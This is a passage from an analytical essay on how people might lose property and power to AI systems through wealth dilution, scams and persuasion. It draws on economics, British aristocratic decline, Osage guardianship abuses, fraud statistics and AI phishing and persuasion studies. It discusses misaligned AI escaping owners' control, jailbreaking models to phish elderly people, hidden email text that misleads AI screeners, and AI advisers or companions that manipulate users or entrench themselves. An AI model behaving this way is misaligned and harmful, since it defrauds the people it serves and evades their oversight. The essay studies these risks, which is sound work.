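Zero spending on consumption is less extreme than it sounds, because AI systems could still use their wealth. *Dos Capital* points out that they don't consume in the way people do. Much of what they bought, such as extra computing power, would count as investment and raise their future income.

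Trammell and Patel apply the same logic to human families. Today a family that wastes its fortune can rebuild it through work, and a talented outsider can overtake an heir. If nearly all income came from capital, the families that saved most and took a sensible amount of risk would end up with almost all the wealth. Families that spent their capital would probably never recover.

### When AI systems could own anything

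Both calculations require a non-human owner, and AI systems can't currently hold property in their own name. A legislature could give them that right, as Assadi proposes. Even without a change in the law, people could place assets in trusts or companies run by AI systems that nobody can overrule in practice. An AI system told to manage a billionaire's estate might keep managing it after his death according to what it thought he wanted. An AI system might also control money through a human who was the legal owner.

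A right to own property wouldn't make an AI system rich. If anyone could copy a capable system, competition would push its pay down towards the cost of its electricity and hardware, as in Caplan's scenario, and it could save almost nothing. Industrialists did well partly because few people had their skills, but owners might be able to create as many AI entrepreneurs as they wanted. An AI system would therefore probably need something rare to sell, or a gift from a person, to build up a fortune.

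A weakness in the argument for dilution is that it's hard to see how AI systems would acquire their first 5% if people owned everything and could still copy, replace and switch them off. They could more plausibly acquire it if some people chose to free them, or if misaligned AI systems escaped their owners' control.

### How a smaller share can mean having less

A shrinking share of wealth makes people poorer in absolute terms when they need things that richer parties also want and nobody can make more of. Bread and clothes get cheaper as machines multiply, but the amount of land on Earth barely changes. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at around 5% and think it could stay low for a long time, but they expect it to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the planet.

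Bidding for land would make fortunes for people who owned a lot of it, and this could even raise humanity's share of wealth again, but tenants would have to pay more or leave. The couple could sell their plot for a lot of money, but if every other plot had risen in price too, they might not be able to buy another place to live. Bidding for energy would be worse in one respect, because most households own no source of it and buy whatever they use.

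A land tax can force owners to sell when prices rise. Suppose the couple's plot is worth $100,000 and they pay 1% of that, or $1,000, in tax each year. If companies building data centres bid the price up to $20 million, the same rate costs $200,000 a year. The couple would probably have to sell, even though they owned the land outright and no law had targeted them. A tax close to the full rental value would go further, because only those who could earn the most from a plot could afford to keep it, and retired couples would rarely be among them.

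Governments now tend to protect homeowners from rising property taxes, but this protection lasts only while voters can influence the government. In 1978, for example, California's voters passed Proposition 13, which generally limits yearly rises in a property's taxable value to 2% until the owner sells.

Taxes on all wealth could do the same damage more slowly. If the couple earn 5% and spend 3%, any yearly tax above 2% shrinks their fortune, and a 4% tax halves it about every 35 years. AI owners who spent nothing would pay the same 4%, but their wealth would still grow by 1% a year. They might also get some of the tax back if the government spent it on things they wanted. A tax that applied equally to everyone would therefore still transfer the economy to the owners who need the least. AI owners might still not support such a tax for fear of being next, as in Assadi's Alaska example.

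### The British aristocracy

Britain's landed aristocracy is a useful test of peaceful decline, because no government there abolished private estates. The historian Lawrence Stone sets out the traditional account in his London Review of Books review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*. In this account, many landed families, especially the less wealthy ones, suffered a sudden financial collapse between 1875 and 1925. Imports from North and South America pushed down the price of British grain and meat. Taxes also rose, and death duties, a tax on what people leave when they die, eventually reached 65%.

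Farmland prices fell by almost two thirds between the late nineteenth century and the early twentieth, and many owners then sold. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* gives the generally accepted figure of about six million acres sold between 1910 and 1921. Most of the gentry estates went to the farmers who already rented them. The owners could sell because the Settled Land Acts of 1882 and 1890 had loosened the family arrangements that kept estates together for future heirs.

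Historians disagree about how large these sales were. In 1921 the *Estates Gazette* announced that around a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years. *England Changing Hands*, a conference paper, puts this at six to eight million acres, which would be nearer a fifth of the roughly 37 million acres that England and Wales cover. John Beckett and Michael Turner think historians have exaggerated the importance of the sales, according to Reviews in History.

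Landowners could sell land without becoming poor. Rothery traced the personal wealth that 250 landowners from Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire left when they died between 1870 and 1935. The amounts ranged from £5 to £1.6 million and averaged about £78,000. Overall they held up through the agricultural depression, because families had moved money out of farmland and into safer investments. The move often made sense. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that by the 1920s land yielded about 3% a year and securities 7% or 8%.

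The evidence on the peers, who held hereditary titles and seats in the House of Lords, is similar. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, looked for estate valuations for all 4,014 hereditary peers who died in that period and found 3,074. They found no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices. The peers came through the depression well, and their wealth began to decline only after the First World War.

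Taxes fit that timing better than cheap grain does. The top rate of death duty rose from 8% in 1894 to 20% in 1910. It doubled to 40% around 1920, reached 65% by 1941 and peaked at 80% after the Second World War. Peers who inherited after the doubling left much less than those who inherited before it. But Bond and Morton attribute part of the apparent loss to tax avoidance, because the valuations exclude assets that families gave away early or put into trusts.

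The peers declined alongside other rich people. *Where Is the Middle Class?* (Cummins, 2021) used English death records from 1892 to 1992 and found that the richest 1%'s share of wealth fell from 73% to 20%. The aristocracy may therefore have lost ground mainly because it was rich, not because landowners were too old-fashioned for an industrial economy.

Most members of the British aristocracy stayed rich in absolute terms. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts peers' average wealth, in today's money, at more than £20 million in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. Even the median peer left over £1 million in every period. An earlier paper by Bond and Morton, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), reports that peers' estates have recovered to Victorian levels in real terms, but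 not relative to the size of the economy.

According to that paper, average wealth among aristocrats hid the decline of the old landed families between the wars, because governments had given peerages to much richer businessmen, who raised the average. The paper's figures also start in 1858, when Britain had been industrialising for a century, so they miss much of the period in which new forms of capital first outgrew land.

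The peers never regained their political power. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land, and in 1911 Parliament removed the Lords' power to block money bills. Death duties then rose from 20% to 80%, and the Lords could not block the increases. In 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers from the House.

The British case supports the worry about taxes set by others more strongly than it supports the five mechanisms of dilution. Owners who saw the new economy coming could buy into it, and many did, but they couldn't keep control of the state.

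Aristocrats also had advantages that non-producing owners might lack. They could become company directors or professionals, and newly rich people wanted to join their class. The ninth Duke of Marlborough rescued his estate's finances by marrying Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress. AI owners might not want titles or marriages into titled families.

### Would human investors keep everything?

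Trammell and Patel expect human investors to keep the wealth, but only a few of them, which is almost the opposite of what the argument for dilution concludes. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages. Once robots could use the hammers, accumulating capital would no longer limit inequality in this way.

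The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. After full automation, the coefficient might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. It would rise further if the rich saved more or earned higher returns. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of household-held stocks, and the poorer half own 1%.

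People in poor countries could fare worst. Those countries have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, and this stops helping once nobody needs the workers. Their natural resources would be of limited help, since foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep tax on capital, with higher rates for the very rich. It would have to be worldwide, because investors can move. In their example, an investor with equal capital in two countries responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country then holds twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade if returns are 5%, and in less than a year if they are 100%.

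Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more optimistic in *Life after work*. They accept that wages would collapse, possibly below subsistence, but expect most people to live far better than now on investments and transfers. They cite Qatar, where citizens can retire at 50 on minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. Mechanize, the company that published the essay, wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so it has an interest in the answer.

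Barnett and colleagues calculate that if full automation raised American output tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. These payments would total about $40 trillion a year, more than the entire American economy produces now but only around 13% of an economy ten times as large. Rich countries already spend a larger share, between 15% and 35% of GDP, on social programmes.

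It is harder to predict whether governments would choose to pay. Barnett and colleagues point out that social spending has grown for a century and that rich people have failed to abolish progressive taxes, which suggests that the rich have less political power than many believe. But governments needed their citizens throughout that century. Qatar is also a doubtful comparison, because its citizens control the police and can deport migrant workers, while an AI workforce might be doing the policing.

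Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that ownership would matter so much. He argues that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything, and it makes little difference who owns the robots. He also finds it odd to imagine that such powerful AI would still obey people and the property laws of 2025. He expects people to keep wanting things made or done by other people. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and 1% two centuries later, because new kinds of work had appeared that nobody could have foreseen.

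Demand for human work would slow dilution, though Thompson doesn't make this point, because when one person pays another for a song or a haircut, the money stays with humans. In the saving example, if half of the 3% that people spent each year went to other people who saved it, the gap would be 1.5 percentage points, and the shares would take 196 years to become equal instead of 98. Thompson's claim about abundance is weaker, because machines can make more of most things but not more land, and people who own no robots depend on those who do.

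In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but disputes the premises. He doubts that humans would keep the capital, could still make sensible decisions about it, or could rely on the law to respect their claims without limit. If AI systems are allowed to own property, he expects them to end up with all of it, because the AI systems pursuing the best returns would get them. He also finds it odd to predict that charitable trusts will grow by saving patiently without considering that AI owners could do the same.

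Mowshowitz is also much less worried about inequality among people. He would be happy with a thousand times his present wealth and no ageing, even if somebody else owned galaxies. A very small tax could then support everyone without capital, provided that people still controlled a government able to collect it. His view here is close to that of Barnett and colleagues, except that he thinks people are unlikely to keep that control.

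All of them would probably agree that the economy could produce enough to keep people comfortable. They differ mainly over whether AI systems would own property, and whether ordinary people would still have a say over taxes once nobody needed their work. Trammell and Patel's forecast has the strongest logic of the four, but it assumes that property rights will stay secure for centuries, which few societies have managed.

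### Whether peaceful decline would be bad

Some people argue that relative decline would be acceptable if it were peaceful, meaning that humans' share of wealth, status and decisions falls but AI systems don't steal human property, take away people's legal rights or make the planet unliveable. Many aristocrats' descendants live better than their ancestors did, with modern medicine and cheap travel, because most industrial wealth was newly created rather than taken from them. Humans could likewise lose their dominance and still be better off as individuals.

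The defence is also a moral one. Parents let their children grow up, acquire property and eventually run the world, and most people don't consider this a disaster. On this view, if an AI system had a mind as rich as a person's and preferences of its own, it would be unfair to deny it the same freedom just because it isn't biological. Kulveit and colleagues, who regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, would be putting too much weight on humans making the decisions.

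The comparison with children assumes that future AI systems would have experiences that matter morally, and nobody knows whether they would. If they had none, people would be handing the future to machines that couldn't enjoy it. Parents also have some reason to trust their children with power, because children usually love their parents and share many of their values, but an AI system might do neither.

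The assumption of peace could also fail. The couple might welcome a world in which AI systems owned most things and left their house alone, but they could not ensure that it stayed that way. Defenders of peaceful decline reply that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to fight, so sharing power early might be safer than trying to keep all of it.

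## Losing property to scams

A scam here means a transfer that someone obtains by giving the owner a false belief, or by knowingly exploiting one the owner already has. In a scam, the couple sign over some of their property themselves, whereas dilution can leave them owning everything they started with.

Suppose a company's agent asks the couple to put $100,000 into a seabed mine. If the agent has invented the survey results, the offer is a scam. If the survey is honest and the mine fails anyway, the couple have made a bad bargain. If the agent convinces them with true and relevant reasons, that is honest persuasion, even if the agent argues far better than they do. The agent might also say nothing false but bury a clause that lets the company issue new shares until the couple's shares are worthless, expecting them to miss it. That counts as a scam under this definition, because the agent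 is relying on their mistake, though a court might well uphold the contract.

### Why non-producing owners would be exposed

A scammer can get only a limited amount from a worker with no savings, because wages arrive a month at a time. Owners who no longer produce live on their assets, and they could transfer much of that wealth to a scammer in an afternoon.

The couple would also struggle to check what other parties told them. Today they could ask a geologist about the mine. In an economy run by AI systems, the survey, the audit and the legal advice might all come from AI systems, and the couple might not be able to understand any of it. They could ask another AI system to check the work, but then they would have to trust that one.

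The most serious weakness of people who no longer produce is that they can't work to replace what they lose. Suppose they have $500,000, earn 5% a year on it and spend $15,000 a year. If a scam takes a fifth of their money, their yearly return falls from $25,000 to $20,000. With the same spending, they need about 14 years to get back to $500,000. A couple with two salaries could make up the loss by working more hours or retiring later.

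### How small chances add up

The expected loss in a year is roughly

attempts × success rate × share of wealth taken.

In this invented example, the couple face 1,000 scam attempts a year, each with a 0.01% chance of working. A successful scam takes 20% of their wealth, so they lose 2% a year on average. With 10,000 attempts, they lose 18% rather than 20%, because each later scam takes a fifth of what is left. The last column below assumes that they earn 5% on their wealth and spend 3% of it each year.

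| Attempts a year | Success rate | Share taken | Expected yearly loss | Yearly growth of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 20% | 18% | −16% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

A loss of 2% uses up everything the couple would have saved, and a loss of 18% halves their wealth about every four years. The last two rows show that a defence can cancel a tenfold rise in attempts by making either the success rate or the share taken ten times smaller.

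Losses vary widely around the average. At 1,000 attempts a year, a household has about a 10% chance of losing anything in a given year. After 20 years, roughly one household in seven has lost nothing, while others have lost a fifth of their wealth several times.

Returns might be much higher than 5% after full automation, and a household earning 30% could lose 18% of its wealth a year and still get richer. But scams would speed up dilution if AI systems ran them and kept the money, whereas human scammers would only move wealth from one person to another. In the earlier saving example, AI owners needed 98 years to match people's wealth. If people also lost 2% of their wealth to those owners each year, they would need only about 23 years.

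The formula also treats its terms as independent, and they probably aren't. Ten thousand attempts a year is 27 a day, and people who received that many would stop answering strangers, so ten times the attempts would cause less than ten times the loss. But AI could also raise the success rate by fitting each message to its reader.

### What the official figures show

Scam losses in the United States are far below 2% of wealth a year, but reported losses are rising fast. People reported $20.9 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Fraud made up about 85% of these losses. The losses rose steeply with age.

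| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $0.6 billion | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Losses among people aged 60 and over grew by 59% in a year, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000 each.

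The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, collects its own fraud reports. IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025* gives the newest figures, from October 2026. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2024 and $600 million in 2020. Losses of $100,000 or more made up 6% of their loss reports but 70% of the money lost.

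Older people don't seem easier to fool than younger adults. They report losing money less often, but their typical losses are larger, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*. In 2024, about 74% of their fraud reports to the FTC involved no loss, perhaps because they are better at spotting fraud or more willing to report a failed attempt. They lose more per scam probably because they have more to lose, which is what they have in common with non-producing owners.

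The recent growth has come mostly from bigger losses per victim. According to the FTC (2025), the number of older people reporting a loss rose by 59% between 2020 and 2024, while the total they lost rose by 300%. In the formula's terms, the share taken has grown faster than the number of successful scams. Cryptocurrency investment fraud fits this pattern, because scammers spend weeks or months winning a victim's trust and then take everything they can. It cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes much of it to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to do the work. AI would let those groups run more conversations than their captives can handle, which is the current limit.

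Nobody knows how much people lose to scams, because reporting is voluntary. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. It estimates that fraud cost older people between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, depending on how much fraud it assumes goes unreported. Fewer than half of the fraud reports it received in 2024 gave the person's age. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, points out that the FTC's data overlap with the FBI's, so the two totals can't be added together.

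Even the high estimates are small next to people's wealth. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), which extrapolates from the FBI's data, puts the true cost for all ages at $148.2 billion, or $1,009 per household. American households are worth well over $150 trillion combined, so this is less than 0.1% of their wealth a year. If people over 60 own at least half of that wealth, the FTC's highest estimate for them is below 0.2% of their wealth a year. A loss of 2% a year would be more than ten times either percentage.

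AI's part in this is even harder to measure. In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints that mention AI. It counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this. People aged 60 and over reported AI-related losses of $352 million, also between 4% and 5% of their total. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise AI was involved, so the real share could be much higher. But the label applies to any complaint that refers to AI, so the count could also include a fraudster who sold shares in an imaginary AI company without using AI. The figures cover only one year, so they can't show a trend.

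### Experiments with AI-written messages

Controlled studies offer better evidence of what AI adds to scams. They use phishing emails, which pose as messages from a sender the reader would trust. Most measure clicks, though, rather than stolen money.

AI quickly caught up with human experts at phishing. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), researchers sent emails to 112 people. Between 19% and 28% clicked the link in a generic phishing email, 30–44% in one that GPT-4 wrote, and 69–79% in one that people designed using expert rules about how readers make mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested 101 people, using newer systems and emails tailored to each recipient. The click rate was 12% for the control emails and 54% for both the human experts' emails and the fully automated ones. Having a person help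 the AI raised the rate only to 56%. The two studies used different participants and emails, so comparing them doesn't give a precise measure of the improvement. More importantly, the automated emails no longer needed an expert's time.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent each of them one to three AI-written phishing emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. One of them, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

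We can't tell from that rate whether older people are more or less vulnerable than the participants in the 2024 study, because the emails were different. There was also no comparison with emails written by people. Heiding and Lermen think their figure may be too low, because the volunteers knew they had joined a study about email and received several messages within days. But a click is only the start of a real scam. The volunteers clicked on about 4.5% of the 268 emails, so a success rate of 0.01%, as in the invented example, would require only about one click in 450 to end in a transfer.

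None of these experiments tested the long conversations that lead to the largest losses. Heiding and Lermen expect AI to make such conversations cheap, and studies of AI persuasion suggest that AI would be good at them.

### The Osage and their guardians

The Osage of Oklahoma held property that looked nearly ideal for people living on assets. The tribe owned the oil under its reservation in common, and each person on the tribal roll received an equal share of the income, called a headright, without having to work the wells. The American Bar Association counts 2,226 headrights and describes the Osage of the oil boom as the wealthiest people per capita in the world. The federal government held the oil in trust for them, and a headright could generally pass only by inheritance.

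Congress also required Osage people, from 3 March 1921, to prove that they were competent to manage their money or accept a guardian, according to EBSCO's *Osage Indian murders*. The tests covered things that many of them had never had a chance to learn. People of full Osage ancestry were especially likely to be placed under white guardians (Library of Congress, 2021). Guardians, who were often local businessmen or lawyers, controlled purchases as small as toothpaste. Adults without a certificate of competence could receive only $1,000 of their income each quarter, which left other people in control of large sums.

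Many guardians took their wards' money. Some embezzled it, and others bought goods and resold them to their wards at inflated prices. The Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror* describes how wards whose allowances were too small to live on borrowed from their guardians, fell into debt and had to give up assets worth far more than they owed. Guardians also obtained some headrights through fraud. National Geographic's *Murder. Greed. Conspiracy. What really happened in Osage County?* cites the historian Dennis McAuliffe's figure that 600 guardians took $8 million in three years, an average of over $13,000 each. Only about two dozen faced corruption charges, and they settled out of court.

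Other people killed for the income. Because outsiders could inherit headrights, some white men married into Osage families to get them. In May 1921, searchers found the bodies of Anna Brown and Charles Whitehorn. Brown's sister Mollie was married to Ernest Burkhart, the nephew of William Hale, a rich cattleman who claimed to be a friend of the Osage. Hale had Mollie's relatives murdered so that their headrights would pass to her, and through her to his family. Hale and Burkhart received life sentences but were later paroled. DocsTeach, a teaching site of the National Archives, puts the number of killings at nearly 60, while National Geographic gives more than 60, and many remain unsolved.

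The law changed slowly. In 1925 Congress barred people without Osage ancestry from inheriting the headrights of anyone who was at least half Osage, which removed much of the motive for murder. In 2011 the federal government paid the tribe $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged the trust. Osage people now have much more control over their income. But Yancey Red Corn, an Osage man, told Voices of Oklahoma that they still have to call themselves "incompetent" to keep their royalties in trust and untaxed.

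Most of the theft by guardians needed little deception, because they already had legal control of their wards' money. Courts appointed them, their wards paid them and couldn't easily dismiss them, and the people who should have supervised them were often their friends. The restriction on selling headrights gave some protection by making them difficult to buy outright, but it didn't stop people from stealing through guardianship and inheritance.

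Unlike future non-producing owners, the Osage were a small minority whose neighbours regarded them as inferior and ran the local courts. If nearly everyone stopped producing, nearly everyone would want honest guardians. But the Osage could appeal to a federal government that had its own investigators and no share in the theft. Owners whose courts and police depended on the same AI systems as their guardians might have no independent authority to appeal to.

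### Defences and their limits

An AI assistant that screens every offer is the most obvious defence, and existing systems are already fairly good at recognising fraud. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, language models sometimes spotted malicious intent better than people did, though they were often slightly less accurate. Heiding and Lermen doubt that screening will be enough. A fraudulent message can be word for word the same as an honest one, attackers can test their messages against the models defenders use, and hidden text in an email can mislead an AI system that reads it. Heiding and Lermen have more confidence in cryptographic proof of who sent a message, which doesn't depend on judging its content.

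An assistant like this raises the guardian problem again. If the couple can overrule it, a scammer will try to talk them into doing so. If they can't, the assistant is their guardian, and whoever controls it controls their property. One compromise is to let the assistant delay payments but never make them, and to let the couple overrule or replace it after a waiting period. The assistant then couldn't steal from them directly, but it could still delay legitimate payments or let an accomplice's scam through. If millions of households used the same assistant, one hidden fault could expose all of them in the same week.

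Payment delays help because they give somebody time to notice the fraud. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze the money in 3,900 cases and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. A freeze can also protect the next victim. After an older person in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account in March 2025, the FBI had the account frozen. When an Oregon city office sent more than $6 million to the same account the following month, the bank recognised it and the city's bank recalled the money.

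But the freezes reached few older victims, saving about $33 million for people aged 60 and over, who reported losing $7.7 billion. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall. A short delay also does little for someone who has trusted a scammer for months. The FBI warned 10,143 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud between July 2025 and June 2026, and 77% of them hadn't known they were being scammed. The Justice Department estimates that the warnings and other interventions prevented $646 million in losses, so a delay probably works best when someone independent contacts the victim before it ends.

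Making banks liable gives them a reason to provide that warning. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. American law mostly covers transfers that the customer didn't authorise, so someone who was tricked into sending the money often gets nothing back. Heiding and Lermen suggest that AI companies should also be liable when poor safeguards lead to losses. But if banks can't prevent the losses, liability only spreads them. If the couple's expected loss stayed at 2% of $500,000 a year, their bank would need about $10,000 a year from them to cover it, and might prefer not to have them as customers.

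The strongest protection against large losses may be an inalienable claim, meaning one that its owner can't sell, give away or pledge for a loan. American pensioners, for example, can't legally sign away their future Social Security benefits. Suppose the couple exchanged their $500,000 for an inalienable income of $25,000 a year. If a scammer emptied their account once a year, just after a monthly payment, they would lose about $2,100 each time, or 0.4% of the claim's value, instead of 20%.

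But the couple couldn't sell an inalienable claim in an emergency, or move their money when a new industry overtook the old one, so they would be more exposed to dilution. Headrights tied the Osage to a single oil field in the same way. An inalienable claim also wouldn't protect the couple from the state that pays it, or from a guardian who collects the payments. It would make most sense for the income they need to live on, while they kept the rest free to invest.

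### Whether defence can keep pace

Failed attempts cost attackers little. With the invented figures, an attempt on the couple is worth $10 on average (0.01% × 20% × $500,000). A scammer who has to pay a person to hold a long conversation may not profit from that, but one whose AI does it for a few cents will. If better screening made success a hundred times rarer, an attempt would still be worth 10 cents, more than the AI costs. Screening might therefore reduce losses without reducing attempts, unless it also made contacting strangers more expensive. One of Heiding and Lermen's proposals would do this by requiring people to prove their identity before they can register a website address.

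Defenders also have advantages. A bank can compare millions of payments, while a scammer sees only his own victims, and the law can slow down every transfer in a country at once. No experiment has yet tested the best current attacks against the best current defences over several years, so there is no good evidence about which is improving faster. If losses of 0.1% of wealth grew by 26% a year while wealth stayed constant, they would reach 2% in about 13 years. However, wealth probably won't stay constant, and part of the recent rise in reported losses may come from more victims reporting them.

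Most defences that don't rely on outwitting scammers need a government to impose them. Banks didn't volunteer to repay every victim, and a household can't make its shares legally impossible to transfer on its own. As with a token tax, governments would have to pass these laws while citizens still had influence.

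## Giving up property and power through persuasion

AI systems could also talk the couple out of their property without lying. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as changing someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. That definition can include fraud and blackmail, so here persuasion means changing someone's mind without a false statement or a threat. Most defences against scams do little to stop it. If the bank phones to check on a payment, the couple will say they want to make it, and they'll be right about where the money is going.

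### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Influence can be manipulative even if every statement is true. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* explains, but it's unclear whether every other form of influence counts as manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, describes manipulation as a way to get people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Good advice does that too, so this description isn't enough to define manipulation.

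According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make people believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks they shouldn't. For example, a fundraiser might make a donor feel guilty while thinking the donor has no reason to. This account covers many standard cases but is hard to apply to AI systems. A system might mention an owner's loneliness only because it learned in training that this helps persuade people, without having any view about how lonely she should feel.

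A more practical test is whether the owner would still agree if she knew the persuader's goal, why it chose those arguments and what it left out.

A widow who has talked to an AI companion every evening for six years might want to leave it her house. AI systems can't own property, so she leaves the house to a trust that will keep the companion running. If she has thought it over and this is what she wants, it's an ordinary gift, even if her relatives find it odd. If the company had trained its companions to bring up wills when users sounded lonely, and she would have refused had she known, it would be manipulation. Courts can already overturn a will if a carer used undue influence, but here her relatives might need years of private conversations and the company's training records to prove it.

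An AI system could also persuade the couple to vote for a law that gives AI systems legal rights. This would be manipulation if the system hid its stake in the result, but having a stake isn't manipulation in itself, since women who campaigned for the vote also stood to gain from winning it. How much the couple would lose depends on which rights the law grants. A right not to suffer cruelty might take little from them. A right to vote could take away nearly all their political influence, because anyone able to copy an AI system could create as many voters as they liked. The couple would have to live with the result even if they had voted against the law.

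A third owner gradually lets an AI adviser decide everything. He starts by asking it which bills to pay, and ten years later it votes his shares and tells him how to fill in his ballot. Perhaps nobody persuaded him of anything, and he relied on the advice because it was good and tedious to check. This is manipulation if the adviser made the alternatives look harder than they were so that he would keep using it, but not if it pursues his goals and he can take the decisions back.

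### Transferring property and delegating decisions

In these examples, AI systems gain influence when the widow and the voters transfer something, and also when the third owner keeps his property and his vote but delegates the decisions.

A transfer of property usually leaves a public record and is hard to undo. Delegating its management to an AI adviser leaves no such record, and the owner can legally end the arrangement whenever he likes. In practice this may be difficult, because he may no longer understand his own investments and any replacement adviser would probably be another AI system.

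Delegated votes also add up across owners. Suppose one company's adviser votes 40% of the shares in a large firm on behalf of thousands of households. The adviser then needs just over a sixth of the remaining shares to win any vote. The households still own their shares, but whoever controls the adviser comes close to controlling the firm.

### How culture could drift

People might also give up power because the ideas around them changed. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread, a little like genes. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts, so ideas that helped the people who held them often spread further, and ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. This loosely limited how harmful a culture could become.

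If AI systems wrote most of the stories, news and advice, and also chose what to pass on, an idea could spread because they could easily understand and repeat it, even if it didn't help people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

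Machines could also produce and test new ideas much faster than people learn to resist the bad ones. Societies have spent decades becoming wary of spam and online radicalisation, and are still learning.

In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but matters less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, while their cultures remain marginal in the states they live in. In the worse outcome, most people become a resource in cultural conflicts they barely understand.

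The couple could lose their property through this kind of drift even without a manipulator. Their grandchildren might hear from tutors, novels and AI friends that it's selfish for humans to own so much, and sincerely vote to give it away. This would pass the disclosure test because nobody would be hiding anything.

This is the most speculative route to losing property by persuasion. The chatbot Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent similar behavior. AI systems still write mostly for human customers, so ideas that people dislike have trouble spreading. That protection would weaken if they accounted for only a small part of spending.

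### AI systems against expert persuaders

Persuasion by a single AI system is easier to test than cultural drift. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

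AI systems beat every group of human persuaders. The effects below are in points on the 100-point scale, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
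| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the topics. They also had good reason to try hard, since they were paid for about eight hours of research and the best performer won £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

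The AI systems' advantage came from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

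The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 of them talked to Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, and 341 had a neutral conversation. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

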